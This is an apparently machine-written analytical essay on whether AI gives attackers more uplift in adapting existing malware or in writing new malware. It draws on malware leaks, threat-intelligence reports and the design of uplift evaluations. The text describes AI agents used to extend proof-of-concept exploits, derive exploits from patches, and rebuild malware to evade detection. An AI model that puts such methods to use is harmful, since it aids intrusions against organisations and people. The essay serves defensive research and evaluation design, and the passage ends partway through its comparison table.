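# Does AI help attackers more with adapting existing malicious code or with writing it new, and do evaluations measure the difference?

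## What is the difference between adapting and creating malicious code, and what does uplift mean?

Malware is software that people write or alter to do harm. It can steal data, spy on its victims, take over machines or lock files until the owner pays. Attackers often do not have to start from scratch, because other people sell, publish and leak malicious code. They can run that code as it is, adapt it to a new purpose, target or platform, or write their own. AI language models can help with both adapting and writing malware. Which they help with more is partly a question about harm and partly one about measurement, because a test of whether a model can write new malware may be a poor measure of how much it helps people adapt existing malware.

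The question goes back to a disagreement among security specialists, which Mercer and Watson (2024) described in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a briefing paper from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK. Some specialists feared that generative AI would lead to sophisticated new threats, while others held that it "merely automates the assembly of existing malicious code found on the Internet". Mercer and Watson focused on whether a model could, on its own, create new malware that exploits undiscovered flaws and gets past the best defences. They concluded that it could not yet, partly because detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

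That verdict applies to the models of 2024, and models have improved greatly since. The reasoning had a gap even at the time, because a count of novel malware would miss an attacker who used a model to improve an old program. The briefing itself gives an example of this, in which hackers used ChatGPT to "improve" an existing data-stealing program. The word "merely" may also understate the risk, since making old code easier to assemble could do a lot of damage even if none of the code is new. Mercer and Watson point out that less skilled attackers already make money with ready-made kits by targeting huge numbers of unpatched machines and succeeding with a few.

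### The basic terms

One official US definition of malicious code, in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, covers code "intended to perform an unauthorized function" that will harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. This definition depends on intent. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, also uses intent to separate malware from tools, which it treats as software that attackers can abuse but whose makers did not intend it for that. MITRE's example is PsExec, which administrators use to run programs on other machines. Such tools are dual-use, and attackers adapt them as well as outright malware.

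A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that causes harm when someone exploits it, according to *Vulnerabilities*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency. A known vulnerability is one that has been publicly disclosed, usually with a patch available. The CVE Program gives each disclosed flaw an identifying number so that people can be sure they mean the same one, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains. An exploit, as MITRE defines it, takes advantage of a vulnerability to make a computer behave in a way its owner did not intend.

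A proof of concept is published code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited. It is usually not ready for use in an attack, and adaptation is the work of making it usable. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes how such code is rated. Under an earlier scale, proof-of-concept code "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", and functional code that works in most situations had a separate grade. The current scale has no such grade. It records whether a proof of concept is public, and whether anyone has reported attacks or knows of kits that make them easier, so it doesn't show how much adaptation remains.

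A variant is a modified version of an existing malicious program. A builder is a program that lets people produce customised copies of a piece of malware without knowing how to program. In September 2022, someone leaked the builder for LockBit 3.0, a strain of ransomware (malware that locks files for payment). Experts confirmed to The Record that the builder worked and that anyone could use it to make their own ransomware (*Experts fear LockBit spread after ransomware builder leaked*, 2022).

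### From unchanged reuse to creation

There is a range between running someone else's program and writing one's own, and most of the interesting cases fall in the middle. Unchanged reuse is at the first end of the range. The attacker runs an existing tool and changes at most its ordinary settings. Copies made with a builder also count as unchanged reuse because the user only fills in the settings, even though each copy is a different file.

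Adaptation begins when someone changes the code. The smallest step is customising, which means altering details of a program to suit a particular victim or campaign. Porting moves a program to another platform, for instance from Windows to Linux. Extending adds new functions, and combining joins code from two or more existing programs. Creation is at the far end of the range, where the main parts of the malware do not come from any existing malicious program.

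*Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives a timeline of LockBit, a ransomware family whose versions cover much of this range. Version 2 appeared in June 2021 with a built-in tool for stealing information. A version for Linux and for VMware ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one server, followed that October. After the leak of September 2022, people outside the LockBit group could use version 3.0 without developing anything themselves. LockBit Green, which appeared in January 2023, incorporated source code from a different ransomware program, Conti. Whether LockBit is new or reused malware therefore depends on which version is meant and what its makers started from.

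The range describes how much of the result comes from existing malicious code, not how difficult the work is. Porting malicious code to an unfamiliar system can take more skill than writing a simple program from scratch. Comparing an easy adaptation with a hard new program will therefore mostly measure the difference in difficulty.

### Where MITRE ATT&CK puts modified code

ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, is widely used by security firms and governments as a common vocabulary. It makes a distinction similar to the one between creating and adapting malicious code. *Develop Capabilities* (2020) covers attackers who build malware or exploits in-house, or who use a contractor but help shape the requirements and keep some exclusivity over the result. *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) covers attackers who buy, download or steal them.

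MITRE has no separate heading for modified code, and its wording and examples suggest different places for it. The wording mostly puts it under obtaining. MITRE says an attacker who does not develop exploits may "find/modify exploits from online" or steal and repurpose other people's. ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, also includes modifying or customising a capability as part of obtaining it.

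MITRE's examples do not divide neatly between developed and obtained code. Its cases of developed exploits include a group known as Leviathan, which rapidly adapted public proof-of-concept code for new vulnerabilities. Its cases of malware development include APT-C-36, a group that added new capabilities to four existing remote-access programs, and RedPenguin, a campaign whose custom malware derived from TINYSHELL, a publicly available backdoor (a hidden way into a system). Yet MITRE lists the J-magic campaign under obtained malware, though it used a custom variant of another public backdoor, cd00r, which seems to be the same sort of thing RedPenguin did. The list of obtained malware even includes Metador, a group that MITRE describes as using unique malware.

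ATT&CK's two headings cover where attackers get their capabilities, which is useful for defenders to know, but they were not meant to judge how original a program is. Counting the entries under each heading therefore can't show the shares of adaptation and creation. AI also appears under both headings. MITRE lists access to language models as something attackers obtain, while its text on developing capabilities now mentions AI as an aid to development.

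### Why the boundary is blurred

Even with better headings, the line would be hard to draw, because almost all new software uses existing libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common jobs such as encryption or network connections. A ransomware author who writes every malicious part will still normally take the encryption from a library. If any borrowed code disqualified a program, almost nothing would count as created. The definition of creation therefore requires only that the main parts not come from an existing malicious program. A program that uses ordinary libraries can still qualify, unless it also takes a main part, such as the file-locking routine, from another gang's ransomware. People could still disagree about which parts are the main ones.

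Language models make adapting and creating harder to tell apart, because they learn from public code and some can search the web as they work. Mercer and Watson discuss an experiment by Richard Fang and colleagues from April 2024 in which agents running on GPT-4 received descriptions of known vulnerabilities and exploited 87% of them. The agents could search the web, and Chris Rohlf later found that public exploits existed for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Mercer and Watson thought it most likely that the agents had looked up the answers rather than written the exploits themselves. The agents may not have used the public exploits, and some of the flaws were newer than the model's training data. But the success rate alone can't be used to distinguish writing an exploit from finding one. An experimenter also has to control, or at least record, what existing code the model could reach.

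### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and the baseline, which is what the same people could achieve without it using search, public code and existing tools. Experiments usually compare similar groups of people, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable, and they warn against comparisons that artificially depress the unassisted group's performance. This matters a great deal for malware, because a baseline group without access to public exploits or leaked builders would do badly at adaptation, and the measured uplift would include help that a download could have supplied.

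Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people alone, so 1 means no uplift. The invented figures below, for one adaptation task and one creation task, illustrate why the choice matters.

| | Adaptation task | Creation task |
|---|---|---|
| Success at baseline | 40% | 5% |
| Success with a model | 70% | 20% |
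| Difference | 30 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 4 |
| Average time at baseline | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Average time with a model | 4 hours | 80 hours |
| Time saved | 6 hours (60%) | 20 hours (20%) |

Measured in percentage points, the model helps twice as much with adaptation, adding 300 successes for every thousand people who try, against 150 for creation. Measured by the ratio of success rates with and without the model, it helps more with creation. It also saves more hours on creation, but a larger share of the working time on adaptation. All of these measures are valid. The difference in percentage points bears on how many more people succeed, and the time saving on how many attacks each of them could attempt. Times need particular care because, if only successful attempts are timed, the people timed with the model may include weaker ones who would have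 failed without it.

A ratio of success rates has more room to grow when the baseline is low. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the largest possible ratio is 1 divided by the baseline rate. With a baseline of 40%, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, while a baseline of 5% allows a ratio of up to 20. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, but no task with a baseline above 20% can reach it. Such a threshold could miss many additional successes where public code already gives people a good start, which is likely to be common with adaptation. At a baseline of zero, the ratio is undefined, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag for a new capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

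### Tests of models, and why a model's own score is not uplift

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help with, tasks that could cause serious harm. Some evaluations give the model a fixed set of problems to solve alone. In others, called red-teaming, testers try to get the model to produce harmful output. A few are trials in which people attempt a task with or without the model's help. For ethical reasons, the tasks are normally safe substitutes for harmful ones, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the real tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also complain that red-teaming exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, before anyone has checked whether a user could act on it.

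A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string of text, the flag, in a system built for the exercise. Finding the flag may require breaking a weak cipher or exploiting a flaw planted in a small website. CTFs began as contests and training for people. They suit AI evaluation because a computer can check the answer immediately and nobody outside the exercise is harmed.

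A model's score when it works alone, on a CTF or any other task, does not measure uplift because it has no baseline. A model that could produce a working copy of some ransomware in nine attempts out of ten would add nothing for a user who already has the leaked builder. A model that fails every task alone might still help a person past the one step where they were stuck. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend measuring people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone result shows whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's work.

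Solo scores are more informative than they used to be because a user can now hand a whole task to a model that works as an agent. If the model accepts the task and the user can use the result, its solo score may be close to what the user would achieve with the model. Solo scores still don't provide the baseline, which is what the user would achieve without a model. For adaptation, that baseline depends on how much usable malicious code attackers already have.

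## How much malware was built from existing code before AI, and how cheaply?

Before language models, attackers had plenty of existing malicious code, some of which they could use without programming. Researchers have found a lot of copied code in malware whose source they could read, and have traced dozens of programs back to a few famous leaks. But none of these studies gives the share of all malware that came from existing code, and their evidence on how much effort or money adaptation took is mostly indirect.

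### Copied code in malware whose source survives

Malware authors rarely publish their source code, the readable text that programmers write, so most researchers work from finished programs, where borrowing is much harder to see. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 428 families, dating from 1975 to 2016. Using two detection methods, they confirmed 984 clones, or stretches of code that appear in more than one program, across 115 projects written in C and C++.

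Those 115 projects don't show how often malware reused existing code. A detector can find a clone only if both programs that share the code are in the collection, so it misses code copied from programs outside the collection. But others can copy code that has been published or leaked, so a collection of such code may contain more copying than malware in general. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

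*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a more recent and much bigger collection of 6,032 Windows programs from the code-sharing site GitHub, dated between November 2000 and February 2025. To find shared code in the C and C++ programs, Li and colleagues used a tool called Deckard. It turns each function (a self-contained piece of a program) into a tree of its grammar, counts each kind of element in the tree, and groups functions with similar counts. Because it ignores names, it can recognise a copy even if someone has renamed all the variables. Deckard also produces some false matches, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can interfere with their family trees.

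Li and colleagues found that viruses and worms from around 2000 supplied code for more than two decades to other types of malware, including keyloggers, which record what people type. Parts of XOR-USB, a program from 2009, turned up in others dated 2010, 2016 and 2021. People also copied old mistakes. One type of programming flaw appeared in 13 of the 20 programs identified as the top reusers of code from the worm Mydoom, but in only 7% of all the C and C++ programs studied. This suggests that people often took code without checking or repairing it, which would have kept the effort low.

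MASCOT still misses the reuse that takes the least work. Li and colleagues left out GitHub copies in which someone had only renamed variables, changed parameters or edited the description. That makes sense in a study of how malware evolves, but it excludes unchanged copies and the lightest adaptations, which may be the most common kinds of reuse. The collection also extends more than two years past the release of ChatGPT, so its latest programs don't strictly belong in a baseline from before AI.

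### Estimates of the effort involved

Both studies estimated costs with COCOMO, a standard model that predicts the work in a software project from its length. The effort in person-months is *a* × (*L*/1000)^*b*, where *L* is the number of lines of code, without comments or blank lines, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the type of project. The development time in months is 2.5 × effort^0.38, and the team size is the effort divided by the time. Li and colleagues give these averages for the two collections:

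| | MalSource | MASCOT |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 456 | 6,032 |
| Length | 6,567 lines | 5,721 lines |
| Effort | 19.37 person-months | 17.47 person-months |
| Development time | 4.38 months | 3.61 months |
| Team size | 1.41 people | 1.11 people |

A typical program in the collection probably took one person a few months or less. The average effort is much higher, at 17.47 person-months, or about a year and a half of work, but a minority of large programs must be pulling it up. Under the formula, a project of that size should take about 7.4 months, twice the average time of 3.61 months in the table. A program that took 3.61 months would need only about 2.6 person-months of effort.

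A more serious problem for estimating the effort of adaptation is that the formula treats every line as newly written. If someone changes 300 lines of a 6,000-line program, the formula, with the constants often used for small projects (*a* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.05), gives about 16 person-months for the variant, the same as for the original. The 300 changed lines on their own would come to about 0.7 person-months, though that leaves out the time needed to understand the other 5,700. The published estimates are therefore closer to the effort of writing a program of a given length from scratch, and they don't show how much work attackers saved by copying.

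The trend in program size is also hard to interpret. Calleja and colleagues found that size and estimated effort grew nearly tenfold per decade. Li and colleagues found that recent programs were somewhat smaller on average than those in the older collection, which they link to the popularity of scripting languages and the growing number of functions available in ready-made packages. If so, shorter programs may do as much as longer ones did because they rely more on other people's code.

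### What attackers did with three leaks

Leaks provide better evidence of how much work adaptation takes, because their dates are known. Researchers can see how soon after a leak other people used the code and how much of it they changed.

Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Its operators used internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers to knock websites and networks offline by flooding them with traffic. Its source code became public at the end of September 2016. Liu and Wang (2018), in *Tracking Mirai variants*, collected over 32,000 samples between August 2016 and May 2018, and detected dozens of variants and more than 1,000 control servers. There were far more samples than variants partly because operators commonly compiled the same code for several kinds of processor, and each compiled version counts as a separate sample. Sample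 counts can therefore greatly exaggerate how much adaptation took place.

Mirai's code spread quickly. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) reports that Mirai made up about 3% of some 13,000 IoT malware samples in 2016, 49% of 34,000 in 2017 and 31% of 81,000 in 2018. Its share fell in 2018, but the number of Mirai samples rose from about 17,000 to 25,000.

Some of Mirai's descendants added new attacks to its code. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) reviews four that together targeted more than 15 newer known vulnerabilities. One of the four, Satori, spread further than the original, peaking at almost 700,000 infected devices, compared with about 600,000 for Mirai in 2016.

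Researchers disagree about how much a botnet can differ from Mirai before it counts as a new program rather than a descendant. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* includes Reaper among Mirai's variants, while Liu and Wang say that Reaper and Hajime only borrowed ideas or code from it. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, treat Hajime as a descendant. They measured it and a second descendant, Mozi, for more than eight months and concluded that there was no longer one canonical IoT botnet.

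Developers of IoT malware still reuse old code. Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware*, reconstructed family trees from more than 93,000 samples and described a "vast amount of code reuse". Jeon, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline*, wrote that most current IoT botnets take their code, or at least their architecture, from Mirai or from Gafgyt, which dates from 2014. They don't give a count to support "most", but in January 2025 they identified a botnet of over a million devices, Rebirth Reborn, and traced it back to Gafgyt. Its developer had removed functions from the older code, including its ability to spread. Jeon and colleagues think this was probably deliberate, but they allow that the developer may have lacked the skill to keep them.

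The second leak was of Babuk, a ransomware program whose source code one of its developers released in September 2021. There were few signs that anyone was adapting the code until early 2022. *Hypervisor Ransomware*, by the security firm SentinelOne, identifies ten ransomware families that used it to attack VMware ESXi, the virtual-machine software that LockBit's makers also targeted. These families emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. SentinelOne says the leak let attackers who might not have had the expertise to build a working program themselves target Linux systems.

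Even a well-organised gang may have needed the leaked Babuk code. Leaked chats from around early 2021 show that the Conti group struggled to get its own ESXi program working. A working version appeared in April 2022, after the Babuk leak, and SentinelOne found code related to Babuk's in an apparent forerunner of that version. The link with another large gang, REvil, is weaker, because reports of REvil's ESXi program date from before the leak. SentinelOne suggests that the gangs may have hired the same developer. It also found that some reports had wrongly traced another program, ESXiArgs, to Babuk. The only notable similarity was that both used the same open-source encryption code.

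Attackers varied in how much of the code they changed. The makers of Cheerscrypt customised the Babuk code, according to Trend Micro, another security firm. SentinelOne found that groups with fewer resources were less likely to make significant changes. Leaked code is easy to copy, but defenders can study it too. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* reports that researchers used the leak to release a free decryption tool about two months later.

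The leak of the LockBit 3.0 builder in September 2022 made copying easier still. Immediately after the leak, the security firm Kaspersky found an attack that used a LockBit variant with a ransom note from a previously unknown group. Its researchers then analysed 396 samples, described in Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*. According to the news site Security Affairs, 312 of them (79%) came from the leaked builders. Many used the default settings with few or no changes, which the researchers attributed to urgency or possibly laziness.

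In 77 of the samples, the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders had made them. This count only roughly indicates how many outsiders used the builder, because some may have kept the LockBit name to frighten victims. Kaspersky later reported that attackers were still using the builder.

Attackers also rely on legitimate software. About 90% of the LockBit samples had an option enabled that uses PsExec, a tool for administrators. This figure covers only one ransomware family, whose users may never have needed the option, so it is not a rate for attacks in general.

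Outsiders used the leaked LockBit builder almost at once, while programs based on Babuk's leaked source code took about a year to appear in any number. The real delay may have been shorter, because, as SentinelOne points out, researchers concentrate on Windows and can miss trends in Linux malware. Attackers may also have had other reasons to wait. Still, we would expect such a delay if changing source code took skills that many attackers lacked.

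### Two opposite conclusions about AI

People can draw opposite conclusions from this history. One is that AI will not help attackers much with adapting existing code, because that was already easy. The LockBit builder is the best evidence for this, because a language model could save the builder's users very little work.

The other conclusion is that AI's effect on adapting malicious code matters more than its effect on writing it new, because so many attacks depend on existing code. A small improvement in work that thousands of attackers do could cause more harm than a large improvement in work that few attempt. This argument needs figures on how often attackers do each kind of work and how much harm results.

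The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because "adaptation" covers both easy and hard work. Filling in a builder's settings, which is really reuse of unchanged code, took almost no effort. But even Conti had trouble moving ransomware to an unfamiliar system, and AI could help much more with that kind of work.

How much AI helps people who copy code depends largely on why so many of them changed so little of it. The original may already have done what they wanted, in which case help with programming would be of little use to them. Or they may have wanted to change more and couldn't, in which case a model that can program might let them do what only better-resourced groups could do before. SentinelOne's finding about groups with fewer resources fits both explanations. Evidence of what attackers do once they have a model would help decide between them.

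The second conclusion depends on frequencies that the existing data can't provide. Source code survives mainly for malware that someone published, leaked or shared on forums. Spy agencies and careful criminals presumably try to keep theirs private. Private malware is largely missing from the data, and it may contain more original work. Famous leaks are also a poor sample of leaks in general, because researchers look for descendants of programs they already know.

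Counts of samples or variants also don't measure harm. In the five months after Mirai's source code became public, the network that appeared to be the largest showed no sign of changes to its code. In October 2016, its operators attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, disrupting access to Twitter, Netflix and other major sites. Another network, whose operators kept modifying their code, ranked 19th out of 33 by the same measure of size.

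## What do reports on attackers show them doing with existing code?

Security firms, AI companies and governments publish threat-intelligence reports on what they have seen attackers do. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe attackers using AI for everything from reusing code unchanged to writing it new. They also bear on whether attackers made few changes to copied code by choice or because they lacked the ability to make more, which the old leaks left unclear. In at least one well-documented case, a person with modest programming skills used AI to turn a public proof of concept into something much larger. But nobody has measured how much the model added in any of these cases.

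### Google's reports from January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, the first report in its series, on what government-backed hackers and propagandists had asked Google's Gemini model to do. Russian hackers, for example, asked it to convert publicly available malware into another programming language and to add encryption to existing code. Google concluded that attackers were becoming more productive but were not yet developing novel capabilities.

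A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) still reported that AI was making attackers more productive. In the last quarter of 2025, it saw gains in researching targets, tricking people and developing malware.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case Google had seen of a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This exploit let someone who had valid login details get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the exploit first. Because the flaw was undisclosed, there was presumably no public exploit to copy, so this counts as creating new code.

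Google's evidence that AI was involved is mostly stylistic. The script had long explanatory notes, a textbook layout and a severity score that a model seems to have made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google argues that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at spotting and older automated tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw but doesn't prove it.

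Google also saw attackers working with existing code. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. Google believes the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. A suspected Chinese group used two public AI tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. But Google found that attackers, like other users, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, so much of the help they get involves no malicious code.

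By September 2026, Google was describing whole attack campaigns that used AI. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. CyberInsider adds that Google attributed the operation to a single financially motivated actor. In November, Google reported that a system of AI agents was turning new patches into attacks without human help. Yet Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google as writing that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". Attackers were still using stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but the speed and scale had changed.

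The series describes attackers moving from small productivity gains to automated attacks, but Google also changed what it looked at over that time. The first report was about Gemini, while the later ones draw on investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Some of what seems new in 2026 may have been happening in 2025 without Google seeing it. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside one of Google's own defence products. This interest may affect which cases Google puts first, though it is no reason to doubt the cases themselves.

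### Talos and the prompt logs

Chat logs are better evidence of how attackers use existing code than finished malware is, because logs can show what a person started with and what they asked the model to change. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs and other files that attackers' AI tools had left behind.

Its clearest case of adaptation involves React2Shell, a known vulnerability in software that many websites run on. An operator used AI to gather public research on the flaw and to expand public proof-of-concept code into a system for stealing passwords, access keys and source code. One target list held 9,180 hosts. Judging by file names, the operator had collected data from 54 targets.

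Talos had the standing instructions that this operator wrote for the AI, along with the resulting tools, logs and stolen data, but found no conversation between the operator and the model. This evidence shows where the code came from and that AI helped to extend it, but not which parts the AI wrote.

Talos rated the operator as a novice-to-intermediate software developer who was better at running intrusions than at building the tools for them. The tools had duplicated code, mislabelled vulnerabilities and features that did not work as advertised, and Talos saw no sign of original vulnerability research. After the Babuk leak, groups with fewer resources were less likely to make significant changes to the code, but this operator made large ones. The case suggests that at least some attackers used to leave copied code alone because they lacked the skill to change it, though a single case can't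 show how many.

Another log records an adaptation that failed. A Chinese-speaking operator's AI assistant downloaded exploit code for an alleged new flaw in the widely used web server NGINX, adapted the code and tried it repeatedly on a live service. The service seemed to be crashing, but the assistant never gained control of it and eventually recorded a failure. Threat-intelligence reports seldom include attempts like this, because there is usually no incident to investigate.

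One person with little understanding of programming, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, had a model write tools for flooding targets with traffic. The tools worked, but this person couldn't fix or improve them without the model's help.

From cases like these, Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Unskilled attackers produced tools that technically worked but had limited functions, while skilled ones built highly effective platforms.

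Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

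Both findings could be right, because Talos judged what people achieved, while the risk score also counts how much the model contributed. A skilled attacker can achieve more with a model than a beginner does, even when the model contributes less to the result. Guru and colleagues may also have weakened the correlation by including only people whom Anthropic had caught and whose activity it could describe in detail.

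Guru and colleagues studied 832 attackers, the largest published set known to have used AI, and found that 560 of them (67%) used Claude for malware development. That figure doesn't separate attackers who wrote new malware from those who adapted existing code, because the researchers classified activity using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which has no separate category for modified code. Their examples include both building and refining scripts.

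### ARTEX and the reuse of AI tools

ARTEX is a free framework that uses AI agents to do most of the work of penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and an outside language model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, directs the agents. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it on October 8, after reports that attackers were using it.

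The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, describes attacks since at least August on banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some cases, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) also warns that such frameworks lower the skill attackers need.

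In the original alert, a compromise involving a cloud-backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprinted the alert six days later, describes "attempted sign-ins" instead. The second version describes much less harm and, as the weaker claim, is safer to rely on.

ARTEX kept spreading after it was withdrawn. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of attackers is certainly much smaller. Many of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, a panel that moves to a new address is counted again, and half of the panels stayed reachable for eight days or less.

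Running ARTEX is unchanged reuse, because the attacker takes a public tool and only tells it what to do. The Hacker News also mentions an analysis of 184 builds from 11 modified copies of the project. These copies would be adaptations if someone changed how the program works, but changing its name or translating a menu hardly counts.

AI might give ARTEX's users a large uplift even though they neither adapt nor write code themselves, because the tool uses a model to do most of the work they avoid. This complicates the argument from the LockBit builder, which seemed to show that AI could add little when attackers reuse a tool unchanged. ARTEX's agents may also write new scripts during an attack, so a single intrusion can involve both a reused framework and new code.

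### Exploits made from patches

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that repairs it. In November 2026, Google described a system it calls exploit_agent, which watches for patches to popular web software, works out the flaw from the fix, then drafts an exploit and runs it. Google found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed. Comments in the files were in Russian, and data from victims suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

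Whether such an attack counts as adaptation or creation depends on what exploit code was public at the time and whether the agents used it, which the published accounts of exploit_agent don't establish. The vulnerability is known, but the agents start from the repaired software, which contains no malicious code. If nobody had published an exploit yet, the main parts of the new one can't have come from an existing malicious program, so it counts as creation. It would be adaptation if the agents had found a proof of concept online and built on it.

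New code can also be based on existing knowledge, as when an exploit is made from a patch for a flaw that someone else discovered. Making such an exploit requires less than finding an undisclosed flaw, so it is weaker evidence of what AI can create than the May 2026 zero-day.

Some coverage may also overstate how far exploit_agent worked by itself. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the words it quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks, which people may have run themselves, and a comment in one file called the system a "pilot".

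Many exploits that AI writes don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were likely AI-generated. A count of AI-written exploits would have risen sharply, though most of the new ones posed no direct threat.

### VoidLink and the AI companies' own cases

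VoidLink, a framework for attacking Linux cloud servers, is some of the strongest evidence that AI can produce advanced malware from scratch. The security firm Check Point analysed it in January 2026. Its developer had accidentally exposed source code and planning documents. The plans set out months of work for several teams, but Check Point concluded that one person directing an AI coding agent had a working version within about a week. The code soon grew to about 88,000 lines. Check Point contrasted VoidLink with earlier AI-written malware, which had mostly come from inexperienced people or resembled existing open-source tools.

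VoidLink's planning documents are better evidence that the malware was written new than a finished sample would be, because they show the developer specifying a new system and the agent building it. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI helped, because a schedule in a plan doesn't measure how long the work would have taken without AI, particularly if a model drafted the schedule. Check Point also thought the developer was capable, which fits what Talos found about skill.

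AI companies can see attackers' conversations with the companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group it calls GTG-20006, whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western agencies link to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had its own malware and used AI agents to monitor whether security products were detecting it. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware.

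This is adaptation, but studies of leaked code would miss it because the group was changing its own private programs. A capable spy agency could always do this work, but AI reduces the time it takes. When defenders learned to recognise a piece of malware, its makers used to need days or weeks to rework it. Anthropic argues that agents can now do that work faster than defenders can update their products.

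Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", with some reason, because the rebuilding evidently did not hide the malware from everyone. ReversingLabs, a security firm that sells malware analysis, says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report.

Other cases are harder to classify. GTG-20006 also used an Android spying program that Anthropic describes as a rebranded version of an existing one, and the group may have changed little more than the program's name. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers a criminal who sold "AI-generated" ransomware as a service. The label means that a model wrote the code, but we can't tell from it whether the model closely followed ransomware already in circulation.

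OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ScopeCreep, an operation in which a Russian-speaking attacker used ChatGPT to develop and refine Windows malware and then disguised it as a tool for video gamers. An attacker might seek this kind of help while improving a borrowed program or while writing a new one, so this case also leaves unclear whether the attacker started from existing code.

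### Ten cases compared

The table marks ten cases by what the attackers did with existing code. The marks don't indicate how much AI contributed.

| Case | Reported by | Mark | Evidence for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | FBI | Unchanged reuse | Attackers ran a public framework and gave it goals. Those who used modified versions may belong under adaptation. |
| React2Shell credential theft | Cisco Talos | Adaptation | The recovered tools extend public proof-of-concept code. No conversation with the model survives. |
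| Failed attack on an NGINX server | Cisco Talos | Adaptation | The session log shows the assistant downloading an exploit and changing it. |
| GTG-20006's rebuilt malware | Anthropic | Adaptation | Agents changed the group's existing malware after security products detected it. |
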